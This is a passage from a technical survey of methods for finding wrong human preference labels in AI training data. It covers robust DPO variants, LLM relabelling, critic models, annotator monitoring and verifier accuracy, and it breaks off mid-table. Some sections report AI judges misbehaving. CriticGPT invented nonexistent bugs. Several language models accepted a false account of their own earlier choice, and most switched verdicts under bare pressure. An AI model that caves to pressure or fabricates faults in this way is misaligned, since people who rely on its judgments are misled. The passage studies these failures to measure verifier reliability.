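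Ordinary DPO minimises −log s, the same loss as for a reward model, so it also pulls hardest on the labels that contradict the model most. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, replace this loss in a method they call Hölder-DPO. At their default setting, the loss for one label is:

loss = −3s² + 2s³

This loss lies between −1 and 0, however strongly a label contradicts the model. Its slope shows how hard each label pulls:

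| Model's lead for the better response | Ordinary DPO, correct label | Ordinary DPO, flipped label | Hölder-DPO, either label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.0003 |

With Hölder-DPO, a flipped label changes the model no more than a correct one on the same pair. If one label in ten is flipped, the nine correct labels outweigh it at every lead, so the lead is no longer capped at 2.2. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that a flipped label's influence shrinks to zero as the correct response's lead grows, and that ordinary DPO and four variants lack this property.

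After training, the flipped labels should stand out because the model gives them a low s. The method estimates what share of labels are bad, then flags that many, starting with the lowest s. To estimate the share, it divides each label's s by the total for all labels, which gives a weight w:

estimated share of bad labels = 1 − (average of w²) / (sum of w³)

In an example with ten labels, nine have the same s and one flipped label has an s of 0. The nine each get a weight w of 1/9, and the flipped label gets 0. The average of w² over all ten labels is 1/90 and the sum of w³ is 1/81. Dividing the first by the second gives 81/90, so the estimated share of flipped labels is 1 − 81/90, or 10%, which is correct because one label in ten is flipped.

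The estimate depends on the trained model giving flipped labels a probability near 0. It is also inaccurate when some pairs are closely matched. Suppose that no labels are flipped, but five of the ten have an s of 0.9 and the other five, on evenly matched pairs, have an s of 0.5. The formula then gives an estimate of 13% bad labels.

In their first test, Fujisawa and colleagues had GPT2-large, a small language model from 2019, continue the openings of film reviews. A sentiment classifier decided which of two continuations was more positive, and the researchers left out pairs with nearly equal scores. They then flipped up to 40% of the training labels at random. The estimated share of flipped labels was accurate up to 20% but too low beyond that. The table gives the results at 40% for several values of γ, a setting that controls how much the loss discounts unlikely labels. The default is 2.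 The recall figures can be calculated from the other two columns.

| γ | Estimated share of bad labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

The default's precision is high partly because it flags too few labels, missing almost half of the flips. A γ of 6 would work better here, but a developer would have to know the true flip rate to see that.

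Detection was nearly perfect on Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4's answers replace low-quality responses, but those pairs are unusually easy. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels, and it picked the right response in 98.9% of Golden HH pairs. The same method reached only 68.2% on UltraFeedback.

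Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of the original HH-RLHF labels were bad. When Fujisawa and colleagues read some of the flagged pairs, they often found a harmful request and two responses that provided information when they should have refused. Both responses in these pairs seem bad, so the 25% is not an error rate.

### FA-DPO: a different flip rate for each pair

The random flips in those tests were equally likely on every pair. Real annotators probably make more mistakes when the responses are long or hard to follow. Xu and colleagues allow for this with a method called FA-DPO, which estimates a separate flip rate e for each pair. Its loss is:

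loss = −log((1 − e)p + e(1 − p))

The expression inside the logarithm is the denominator of the flip formula above. A small statistical model (a logistic regression) predicts e from the two responses' lengths, their implied rewards, and how predictable their wording is to the language model. For each, it uses an average and a difference, both calculated without regard to which response the annotator chose. Training first warms up this flip model, then alternates between updating it and updating the language model.

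The same margin can lead to different conclusions about a label, depending on the pair's estimated flip rate. At a margin of −2, the chance that the label is flipped is 28% if the pair's flip rate is 5%, but 76% if it is 30%. If the estimated rate is above 50%, training treats the label as evidence for the response the annotator rejected.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues built a flip model of the same kind with random settings. They flipped the label of every pair that this model gave a flip rate of at least 80%, and adjusted the model so that 10–40% of all labels were flipped. They then used FA-DPO to try to recover the pattern from the lengths alone. In their plots, the predicted flip rates closely match the real ones, and the flipped pairs are clearly separated from the others. The detection results appear only as plots, so they are hard to compare with Hölder-DPO's precision.

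The test shows that FA-DPO can find a pattern in the flips when there is one. But wrong clicks may have nothing to do with length, which would leave the method little to learn from. It also can't fully separate mistakes from close calls, because either could produce evenly split labels.

### Asking a language model to choose again

All the methods so far learn from human labels, so they treat a misjudgement that most annotators share as correct. A verifier can avoid this by judging the responses independently of those labels.

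Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, used GPT-4, then the leading model, to relabel HH-RLHF. They asked it four times which response in each pair was better. If it gave the same answer at least three times, that answer became the new label. They removed pairs with a two-two split, which they considered vague, and pairs with a toxic chosen response, identical responses or an empty response.

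| Result for the training set | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agrees with the original label | 51,714 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4 prefers the other response | 20,938 | 27.5% |
| Vague | 2,368 | 3.1% |
| Toxic, identical or empty | 1,236 | 1.6% |

GPT-4's disagreement with the annotators was mostly consistent, although random answers could often pass the three-out-of-four rule. If GPT-4 had no preference and answered at random, it would still meet the rule 62.5% of the time, and in half of those cases it would contradict the original label. Yeh and colleagues note that GPT-4's choices can split evenly when two responses differ only subtly. Random answers would produce a two-two split 37.5% of the time. Since only 3.1% of the pairs were vague, at most about 8% could have had random answers, and these would explain fewer than 3 of the 27.5 percentage points of disagreement.

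GPT-4 can consistently disagree with a correct label because of its own bias. The paper's prompt template always puts the originally chosen response first. If GPT-4 tended to favour the first response, it would approve some wrong labels, and if it favoured the second, it would overturn some correct ones. Asking four times in the same order can't fix either problem. The template also tells GPT-4 to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, while the original annotators may have weighed them differently.

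The version Yeh and Li tested in 2025 corrects the first fault. It shows GPT-4o the two responses in random order, has it score each one, and flags the label if the rejected response scores higher.

Four methods put the share of suspect labels in HH-RLHF at around a quarter: negative margins (25%), Hölder-DPO (25%), GPT-4 (27.5%) and relabelling by three laboratory members (25%). The similar totals give only limited support to these estimates, because each method can be counting different labels. If two methods each flagged a random quarter of the data, only about a sixteenth of the data would be flagged by both. It would be useful to compare the lists and have people review the labels on which independent methods agree.

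### OpenAI's critic model

A language model can also look for specific faults in a response and leave the rating to a person. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one. They then compared and rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT through RLHF.

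In one example, a function was supposed to open only files in the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that files in another folder whose name starts the same way would also pass the check. An annotator who read the code quickly could easily miss this and label the answer correct.

OpenAI then ran the critic on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that annotators had rated "flawless". Each rating covered a single response, and most of the tasks did not involve code. Whenever the critic named a problem, a contractor reviewed the response alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating, which exposed hundreds of errors. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" responses without critiques, the new rating was similarly low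 only 6% of the time.

The critic may have picked out worse responses, or its critiques may have persuaded contractors to be harsher. Having other contractors rate the flagged responses without seeing the critiques would separate these effects. About three in four flags did not lead to a substantially lower rating, so precision was modest. Recall is unknown because contractors reviewed only the flagged responses.

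Many of the critic's complaints were trivial, and some described bugs that did not exist. An invented bug is a serious problem in a verifier, since a reviewer who believes it may replace a correct label with a wrong one. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. To control this balance, they generated 28 critiques for each answer, each made up of comments on quoted passages, and kept the one with the highest total:

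total = reward model's score + length setting × number of quoted passages

A higher length setting favours longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but report more that don't exist. The researchers didn't know which setting would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have required a separate round of data collection.

Contractors who started from the critic's comments often deleted some of them, and the critiques they submitted had fewer invented bugs than the critic's own, but more than critiques written by contractors who worked alone. All these results come from models of the GPT-4 generation, so they are a poor guide to how often a current model would invent a bug.

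### Finding careless annotators

A developer can look for annotators who make many mistakes instead of looking for individual mistakes. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares two ways of doing this. It assumes that an annotator judges a share η of the pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest.

In expert-based monitoring, an expert labels some of the same pairs, and the developer counts how often the two agree. In self-consistency monitoring, the annotator unknowingly labels some pairs twice. The expected rates are:

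agreement with the expert = 1/2 + c × η/2

agreement with oneself = 1/2 + (1 − δ) × η/2

Here c measures how strongly careful annotators and the expert lean towards the same responses. It is 1 if everyone always prefers the same response and 0 if each pair divides people evenly. The quantity δ accounts for careful people changing their minds, so that they contradict themselves on a share δ/2 of the repeated pairs.

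The methods differ a lot when people's tastes vary. The table compares a fully careful annotator with one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs. The last column estimates how many pairs a developer must check to tell the two annotators apart, with a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other.

| Check | Agreement, careful | Agreement, guesses on a fifth | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, when people split 70 to 30 on every pair | 58.0% | 56.4% | about 10,300 |
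| Expert, when people split 90 to 10 | 82.0% | 75.6% | about 440 |
| Repeated pairs, with δ = 0.1 | 95.0% | 86.0% | about 110 |

The paper calculates how well the best possible test could do on three real datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Even with a test given the exact split of people's preferences on each pair, an expert would have to check 100–500 labels for each annotator, which is a large part of the work of someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week. The paper points out that a company that could afford this could pay the experts to label the data instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

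Repeated pairs are cheaper, but they measure only the product of η and (1 − δ). A match rate of 86% fits both the annotator who guesses on a fifth of the pairs and a fully careful one who often changes their mind (δ = 0.28). According to the paper, δ should be small for careful people. But in the small retest of chatbot answers, people repeated only 68% of their choices, which implies a δ of 0.64 if they were all careful.

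Someone who always picks Response 1 would also pass with a perfect score, unless the developer swaps the responses the second time.

### Estimating the attention of ordinary users

Chatbots sometimes show users two replies and ask which is better. The company can't easily make users answer the same question twice, and having experts check every conversation would be far too expensive. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking the two replies from models of unequal strength. Attentive users should then prefer the stronger model more often than careless ones do:

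probability of choosing the stronger model = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here η is the user's attentiveness and μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model. If μ is 0.9, users who pay attention half the time choose the stronger model 70% of the time, and those who click at random choose it 50% of the time.

A program starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users. It uses each user's votes to calculate how attentive they probably are, revises its guess to fit these results, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The company can then drop the votes of the least attentive users.

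Votes alone aren't enough to determine how attentive an annotator is (η), because they also depend on how often an attentive annotator would choose the stronger model (μ). If someone chooses the stronger model 60% of the time, they may be fully attentive to two similar models (η = 1, μ = 0.6) or barely attentive to two very different ones (η = 0.2, μ = 1). Cai and Li therefore suggest estimating μ separately, by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs. If the models are equally good, the method can't measure attention, because everyone is expected to choose each model half the time.

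Cai and Li tested the idea on 400 simulated users with 50 votes each. A reward model made the careful choices, and the rest were random. The simulated users differed only in how much attention they paid, whereas real users also differ in taste. Someone who carefully chooses the weaker model's shorter replies would look careless, and the filter would remove their votes. Cai and Li discuss letting μ vary between groups of users, but this would help only if people with unusual tastes end up in their own group.

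### When a screening rule flags nobody

Comparing annotators with two references could reduce such false accusations. Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Auto-Features* on a task unrelated to preferences, in which annotators matched phrases in car adverts to entries in a list of the car's possible features.

The researchers first checked whether a language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was reliable enough to serve as a reference. Its agreement with the human annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.68, compared with 0.64 between two humans. Because the two figures came from different samples, the researchers concluded only that the model was as reliable as another human annotator. The model then labelled all 5,440 records, and the researchers compared its labels with those from 44 annotator accounts.

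Under a rule fixed in advance, an account was suspect only if it agreed poorly with both the model and other annotators. The rule flagged no accounts. Two people had done the same task in only 108 cases, which left about six comparisons with another annotator for each account involved. Some accounts had no such comparisons, so the rule could not flag them.

The researchers then removed two accounts for poor agreement with the model alone. One had a kappa of 0.03 on six records and the other had 0.23 on 24. Such small samples are weak evidence by themselves, but the researchers also read every affected record and found that both annotators had clearly misunderstood the task. For instance, the word "Alarm" was linked to a power socket and a leather-trimmed steering wheel.

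Manual review can rarely show clearly that a preference label is wrong, because an unusual choice may be sincere. It is therefore more important that annotators label enough of the same records, and a project has to plan for this before the work begins. If all 44 accounts had labelled the same 20 records, each could have been compared with the 43 others on all 20. This would have taken 860 extra labels, or about 16% more work.

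## How far can an automated verifier's flags be trusted?

A flag means only that a verifier disagrees with a label. Its value depends on the verifier's precision and recall, and measuring those requires finding out which labels are wrong. Few of the projects described so far did this for human preference labels. Many report how often a verifier agreed with annotators, which is easier to measure but easy to misread.

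### Airbnb's agreement scores

For their experiment on timing, Zhao and colleagues published separate scores for the human reviewers and the unnamed language model, as well as their average. (The project used GPT-4 for a different task, rating how helpful replies were.) The table shows each reviewer's agreement with the labels that Airbnb's support agents recorded during the conversation or afterwards.

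| Label | During: model | During: people | Afterwards: model | Afterwards: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred draft | 62.6% | 72.3% | 61.0% | 72.8% |
| Decision to use a draft | 76.7% | 74.2% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Relevance of documents | 91.7% | 97.5% | 91.7% | 98.5% |
| Missing knowledge | 76.1% | 76.8% | 57.6% | 70.3% |

Zhao and colleagues report a correlation above 0.90 between the model's evaluations and people's. They conclude that the average of the two is as reliable as human review and much cheaper. They probably calculated the correlation from the eight pairs of percentages in the table, which have a correlation of 0.90.

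That correlation shows that the model and the people rank the kinds of label in a similar order. Both agree most with the agents about documents and much less about preferences. The correlation doesn't show that they object to the same individual labels. A model that flagged labels at random, at the table's rate for each kind, would produce the same correlation.

The table does limit how precise the model's flags can be. During conversations, the model disagreed with 37.4% of the preferences and the people with 27.7%. If both reviewed the same labels and the people were always right, between 0% and 74% of the model's flags were correct. The upper limit is much lower for the relevance of documents, where agreement was highest. The model disagreed with 8.3% of those labels and the people with 2.5%, so at most 30% of the flags were correct. Airbnb could settle the matter by publishing how many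 labels both reviewers flagged and how many each flagged alone.

The preference scores also conflict. The live system scored 83.2% in Airbnb's comparison with its older process, but the same tool averaged about 67% in the timing experiment. For the other two labels in that comparison, the figures differ by less than three points. The paper doesn't explain the gap in preference scores. The 83.2% may exclude weak preferences, since Airbnb's pipeline selects clear ones for training and reviewers should agree with those more often. If 67% is the better figure, the live system improved agreement on preferences by about 4 points, not 20, over the older process's 63.5%.

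The model also accounts for most of the apparent harm from delay. When agents recorded missing knowledge afterwards, agreement fell by 6.5 points for people and 18.5 points for the model. Agents do seem to forget what they had to add, but probably less often than the average fall suggests, because part of that fall comes from the verifier.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate verifier raises many false alarms when wrong labels are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a verifier flags 80% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones. It flags 800 wrong labels and 900 correct ones, so its precision is only 47%. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

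| Share of labels that are wrong | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged | Precision | Wrong labels missed | Share of all labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% | 100 | 13.5% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% | 200 | 17% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 67% | 400 | 24% |

A precision of 47% is high enough for choosing which labels a person should recheck, because almost half of the flagged labels are wrong, compared with one in ten labels picked at random. But it is too low for automatic correction. If a program flipped all 1,700 flagged labels, it would correct 800 errors and introduce 900 new ones, leaving the dataset with 1,100 wrong labels instead of 1,000.

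Reducing false alarms usually improves precision more than raising recall does. With 10% of labels wrong, perfect recall would raise precision from 47% to only 53%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 64%.

### Estimating the error rate from the flag rate

In the middle row of the table, the verifier flags 17% of the labels although only 10% are wrong. A developer who knows the verifier's recall and false alarm rate can correct for this:

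error rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate) = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 10%

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect tests of any kind. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. It also works for a verifier that marks labels as suspect or sound.

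The estimated share of wrong labels depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If that rate were 5% instead of 10%, the same flags would imply that 16% of the labels were wrong, and if it were 12%, they would imply 7%. Developers therefore need to measure the verifier's detection and false alarm rates on labels whose correctness they know. If they use 100 wrong and 100 correct labels, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% range of roughly 2% to 18% around the estimate that 10% of labels are wrong. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from using the correct labels to estimate the false alarm rate. Lee and colleagues suggest testing a few labels of each kind first, then choosing the mix of wrong and correct labels that narrows the range most.

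But a developer usually doesn't have 100 labels known to be wrong. If 10% of labels are wrong, finding 100 takes careful rechecking of about 1,000 randomly chosen labels. Counting the errors in that sample gives the error rate to within about 2 points. Using the same 1,000 labels in the correction gives it to within about 3 points, so the human audit alone is better for a single dataset with this verifier.

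The correction is more attractive when a developer can reuse the measured rates on new data, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this works only if the judge behaves the same way there. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 test pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs consisted of two human comments, a type missing from the test set, so the researchers call applying the rates to them plausible but untested.

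If 10% of preference labels were wrong, a verifier with the same rates would have a precision of 75%. Assuming constant rates would be riskier for preference labels, because a verifier that makes few errors on arithmetic may make many on questions of taste.

The correction also becomes unreliable when the verifier is weak. If recall is 30% and the false alarm rate is 20%, a change of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the estimated error rate by ten percentage points. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that monitored AI agents handling live transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure. The paper argues that if such a monitor reports no failures, nobody can put an upper limit on the true failure rate without independent human data.

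All these methods assume that the people who recheck the labels are right. If they aren't, the measured recall only shows how well the verifier agrees with them, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains. Suppose that reviewers reject 90% of the wrong labels in the earlier example and 5% of the correct ones, or 1,350 labels in total. If their errors are independent of the verifier's, the verifier flags 765 of these, so its recall appears to be 57% when it is actually 80%.

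The paper shows how to correct this distortion when the reviewers' error rates are known, again assuming the errors are independent. Shared errors distort the result in the opposite direction. If the reviewers miss exactly the 200 wrong labels that the verifier misses, the verifier's recall appears perfect.

### When people decide between the verifier and the label

The most direct way to test a flag is to have people decide whether the verifier or the label is wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) did this in *Verifying the Verifiers* for 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, in which each label records whether a document supports a statement. The verifiers were o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B.

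At least one of the four disagreed with the label in 40% of the examples. To reduce false alarms, Seo and colleagues had three language-model judges assess the reasoning behind each disagreement. One checked that the reasoning covered the whole statement, another that it led to the verdict, and the third that each step was sound. The researchers kept only the 344 cases that all three judges approved.

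Two of the paper's authors then examined each case and concluded that 117 labels were wrong, 68 flags were wrong and 159 examples were ambiguous. One ambiguous example depends on whether the reader knows that "Red Devils" is a nickname for the football club Manchester United.

The precision is therefore 34% if only clear errors count, or 63% if the ambiguous cases are left out. The two people agreed on only 52.4% of the cases at first, and they revised many of their answers in a second round. They were also judging the verifier's written reasoning, which may have persuaded them. Nobody checked the examples that weren't flagged, so recall is unknown.

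In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models. They compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a much cheaper commercial service that returns a verdict and probabilities but no reasons. A team member judged every disputed item in a set of 990 without seeing the label or either model's answer. Claude Fable 5.1 gave a second opinion, and one author decided the 39 items on which it and the team member disagreed.

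The items came from three benchmarks. RewardBench contains preference pairs on chat, safety and reasoning. JudgeBench contains pairs that test correctness on harder questions in areas such as maths and code, and HaluEval tests whether supplied evidence supports an answer. The table combines results from the two studies. The counts for single models on JudgeBench and HaluEval follow from Li and colleagues' breakdown of the disputes.

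| Verifier | Labels checked | Flags | Label wrong | Label right | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues' four models | Statements and documents | 344 | 117 | 68 | 159 |
| GPT-6 Astra | HaluEval | 32 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | JudgeBench | 24 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| JEV | JudgeBench | 75 | 1 | 60 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra and JEV, both disagreeing with the label | RewardBench | 14 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

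GPT-6 Astra's precision was 88% on HaluEval but only 8% on JudgeBench, even though it matched 93% of the JudgeBench labels. The benchmarks' error rates largely explain the difference. At least 28 of the 240 HaluEval labels were wrong, so there were many errors to find. Very few wrong labels were found in JudgeBench, so most of the model's disagreements with the labels there came from hard questions or pairs with no clear winner.

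JEV did worse on JudgeBench because it often failed to work out the right answer. It matched GPT-6 Astra on tasks where a reader can tell the right verdict from the text, but did much worse on logic puzzles, maths and code. A developer could still use JEV to check easy labels and send its low-confidence cases to a stronger model.

Preference pairs are closer to the usual use of a verifier, but the evidence on them is thin. On RewardBench, human judges sided with the models in five of 14 cases and with the labels in four. A flag from two current models was therefore little more reliable than a coin toss in this sample, though 14 cases are too few for a firm estimate. Li and colleagues also note that their sample was not a random audit and that the human judges belonged to the research team.

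*Skywork-Reward-V2* offers more encouraging evidence from reward models. In one step, programs kept or flipped the labels in a large pool of response pairs. The researchers then sampled pairs from both groups and asked people which response was better.

| Reward models used | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier Skywork models | 71% | 60% |
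| The project's model and one trained only on human-checked labels | 86% | 92% |

The earlier models were poor verifiers, because people rejected two in five of their flips. Training on carefully checked labels raised the precision to 92%. However, models had produced many of the labels in the pool, so the figures may not apply to human labels.

A verifier can do well when errors are common and answers are relatively easy to check, as in formal logic. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, examined datasets that pair sentences with logical formulas. Two reviewers found that 42.5% of the 275 formulas they checked in one dataset were wrong. The language model Gemma 4 flagged only about 3% of the correct ones. At those rates, 92% of its flags would be right even if it caught only half of the errors.

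Reviewers who followed the model's flags could bring that dataset to 90% accuracy after checking about 20% of the formulas, partly because the model also proposed corrections. Without the flags, they would have had to check over 76%. Brunello and colleagues let the model answer "uncertain" as well as "yes" and "no", because many sentences have more than one defensible translation.

### Mistakes that verifiers share

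Several verifiers can agree on a flag and still be wrong, because models make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled. Kohli counted a model's answer as wrong if it differed from the most common human answer.

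The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By the formula used earlier for annotators who work in teams, the nine votes carry as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes.

Adding more models of the same kind barely helps, because with this correlation even an unlimited number could not exceed about 2.6 effective votes. The result was similar on preference pairs from RewardBench, where the nine models were worth 2.0 effective votes.

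All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it matched the human majority 91% of the time, far below the 99.99% that Kohli calculates for independent judges of the same accuracy. The earlier example of six reward models assumed independence, so its 99.8% precision for unanimous flags is much too optimistic.

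Some of the shared errors may be defensible answers, because Kohli deliberately included many items that divide people. Hard items could also cause every model to err. But in Kohli's simulation of independent judges, item difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

More recent models also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors, even with a large reasoning budget. Using more expensive models from the same companies didn't remove the correlation. The paper lists several possible causes, including similar training and unstated conventions in the human labels, but its data can't distinguish between them.

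Using a better model can correct particular weaknesses in a verifier. Li and colleagues tested whether judges favour a worse answer because it is more elaborately written. JEV's accuracy fell from 85.4% on pairs written in the same style to 76.6% on pairs where the worse answer was more elaborate, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. A verifier this resistant to style could catch labels where annotators chose the worse answer because of how it was written.

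A verifier's lack of evidence is harder to overcome. Li and colleagues asked three models whether general answers contained false claims, without giving them any sources. GPT-5.4 matched 56% of the human labels and JEV matched 53.5%, which is close to guessing. Their average stated confidence was 96% and 91%, so a developer who trusted only confident flags would have kept most of the wrong ones.

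### Subjective pairs

A verifier can't check questions of taste against a source. Skywork's researchers tested four ways of judging pairs against the labels in their own checked dataset. They separated objective pairs, on which there should be little controversy, from subjective ones.

| Who judged | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
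| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

People's agreement with the reference labels was 5 points lower on subjective pairs, and the unaided models' agreement was 12 points lower. If the reference labels are right, a verifier that flagged every disagreement would wrongly flag 37% of correct subjective labels. If 10% of these labels were wrong and the verifier caught them all, only 23% of its flags would be right.

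The reference labels came from people who could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves, so the labels aren't independent of the methods in the table. The similar examples came from the same set of human-checked labels and may have taught the models the annotators' tastes as well as general standards. That would help the models predict these annotators' choices, but a dissenting annotator could still be sincere.

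In an appendix on the project's lessons, the researchers call language models more efficient and reliable than their annotators on maths and code. But they found that different models had strong biases of their own when a question had several good answers, had no good answer, or required outside knowledge. They therefore prioritised objective pairs and discarded pairs that an annotator could not decide on. Early verifiers included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later ones included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. Current models would probably score higher on objective pairs, but they could not work out which of two good poems a particular person preferred just by reasoning better.

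Disagreement between people can also make a verifier look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) studied models that judge summaries of computer code and notes describing code changes. Researchers usually combine several people's ratings into one label and compare the model's rating with it. According to the paper, this often makes the model appear to match or surpass people when they disagree with each other. A fairer test reports results separately for items people agree on and items they don't.

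Li and colleagues' second opinions show the same contrast. Claude Fable 5.1 and the human judge agreed on 93% of the disputed HaluEval items but only 58% of the disputed preference pairs from RewardBench.

### When annotators defend a choice they didn't make

Comparing a label with the annotator's own reasons avoids the question of taste, but it assumes that the reasons reflect the original preference. *Aligning to Illusions* tested this assumption with 50 people recruited online, who each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, participants saw a new page with one response labeled as their selection and were asked to justify choosing it. For four of the 20 pairs, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

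Participants pointed out 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. For the rest of the swaps, they wrote justifications about as long as their genuine ones, in about the same time. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed 13% of the swaps.

In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose the response that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other response, which wrongly said Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised it as specific and accurate, citing its claim about the planet's brightness.

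Consistency checks have a serious problem if annotators justify labels they clicked by mistake. Suppose an annotator prefers Response 1 but clicks Response 2, and the next page displays Response 2 as their choice. They may then explain why Response 2 is better, and a verifier that compares the explanation with the label will find no conflict. Tools that show annotators their recorded choice before asking for reasons could therefore hide the misclicks that the reasons are supposed to reveal.

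*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the researchers in the original experiment with faces could detect the mismatch because they had an independent record of what each person chose. A labelling project has no such record after a wrong click, because the click is the only evidence of the choice.

Real checks would probably do better than the 9% suggests, because some participants who didn't report a swap still wrote justifications that described the response they had originally chosen. A grounding check like the one in PrivacyAlign could catch these cases.

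The page also made the swap hard to notice, because it hid the other response and didn't say whether the displayed one was A or B. An annotator who sees both responses and has to write "@Response 1 is better", as in NVIDIA's projects, has more chances to catch the mistake. Participants' preferences may also have been weak. Their choices matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, barely better than chance, and people may care less about a swap between two responses they find equally good.

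The researchers counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the displayed response was the wrong one, so someone who noticed but wrote a justification anyway counted as blind to the swap. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. The distinction makes little difference for a labelling project, because an annotator who notices an error but doesn't report it leaves the same data as one who misses it.

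Finally, the participants clicked correctly and the experimenters changed the result. Someone who clicks the wrong button may notice at once, before another page appears, and the experiment doesn't measure how often that happens.

A project could avoid much of the problem by having annotators write their comparison while both responses are on screen, before they click their choice. A mistaken click couldn't influence a justification already written, so the contradiction between the two would remain visible. Because writing first makes annotators think harder, it might change which response they prefer, but their reasons should still match their intended choice. The experiment did not include this order.

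### Language models that accept a false account of their choice

The same paper tested 15 language models as judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. Each model chose between two responses and gave its reasons. The researchers then calmly told it that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false account in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

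The models had an advantage over the human participants because their earlier reasons were still in their context. When the researchers first asked for a choice without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still objected nearly every time, perhaps because they reread the two responses. Acceptance was also more common when a model's first choice contradicted the dataset's human label, which the researchers took as a sign of a weak preference.

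Open pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, the researchers correctly stated which response the model had chosen, but said the other was much better and asked it to reconsider. Across the 13 models with valid results, the median rate of switching was 91.4%, although the objection contained no argument that could have justified the change.

A verifier could fail in the same way when an annotator disputes its flag, so a withdrawn flag would be poor evidence that the label was right. It is safer to have the model judge the pair again in a new session, without the annotator's objection or any hint of the recorded choice. The test didn't include the strongest models of 2026, so a project should run the test on its own verifier before letting annotators dispute the verifier's flags.

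## Does removing or correcting flagged labels improve the trained model?

Correctly flagging a wrong label helps little if the label wasn't making the trained model worse. Researchers can measure the harm from wrong labels by deliberately flipping labels and seeing how the trained model changes.

### What deliberate flips do to a reward model

*Aligning to Illusions*, the source of the choice blindness experiments, also describes a training experiment with HH-RLHF. The researchers randomly selected 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs. They trained a reward model on each version of the data and tested it on 8,552 pairs with unchanged labels. The table gives results for the smaller of their two models, which has 86 million parameters.

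| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the model without swaps |
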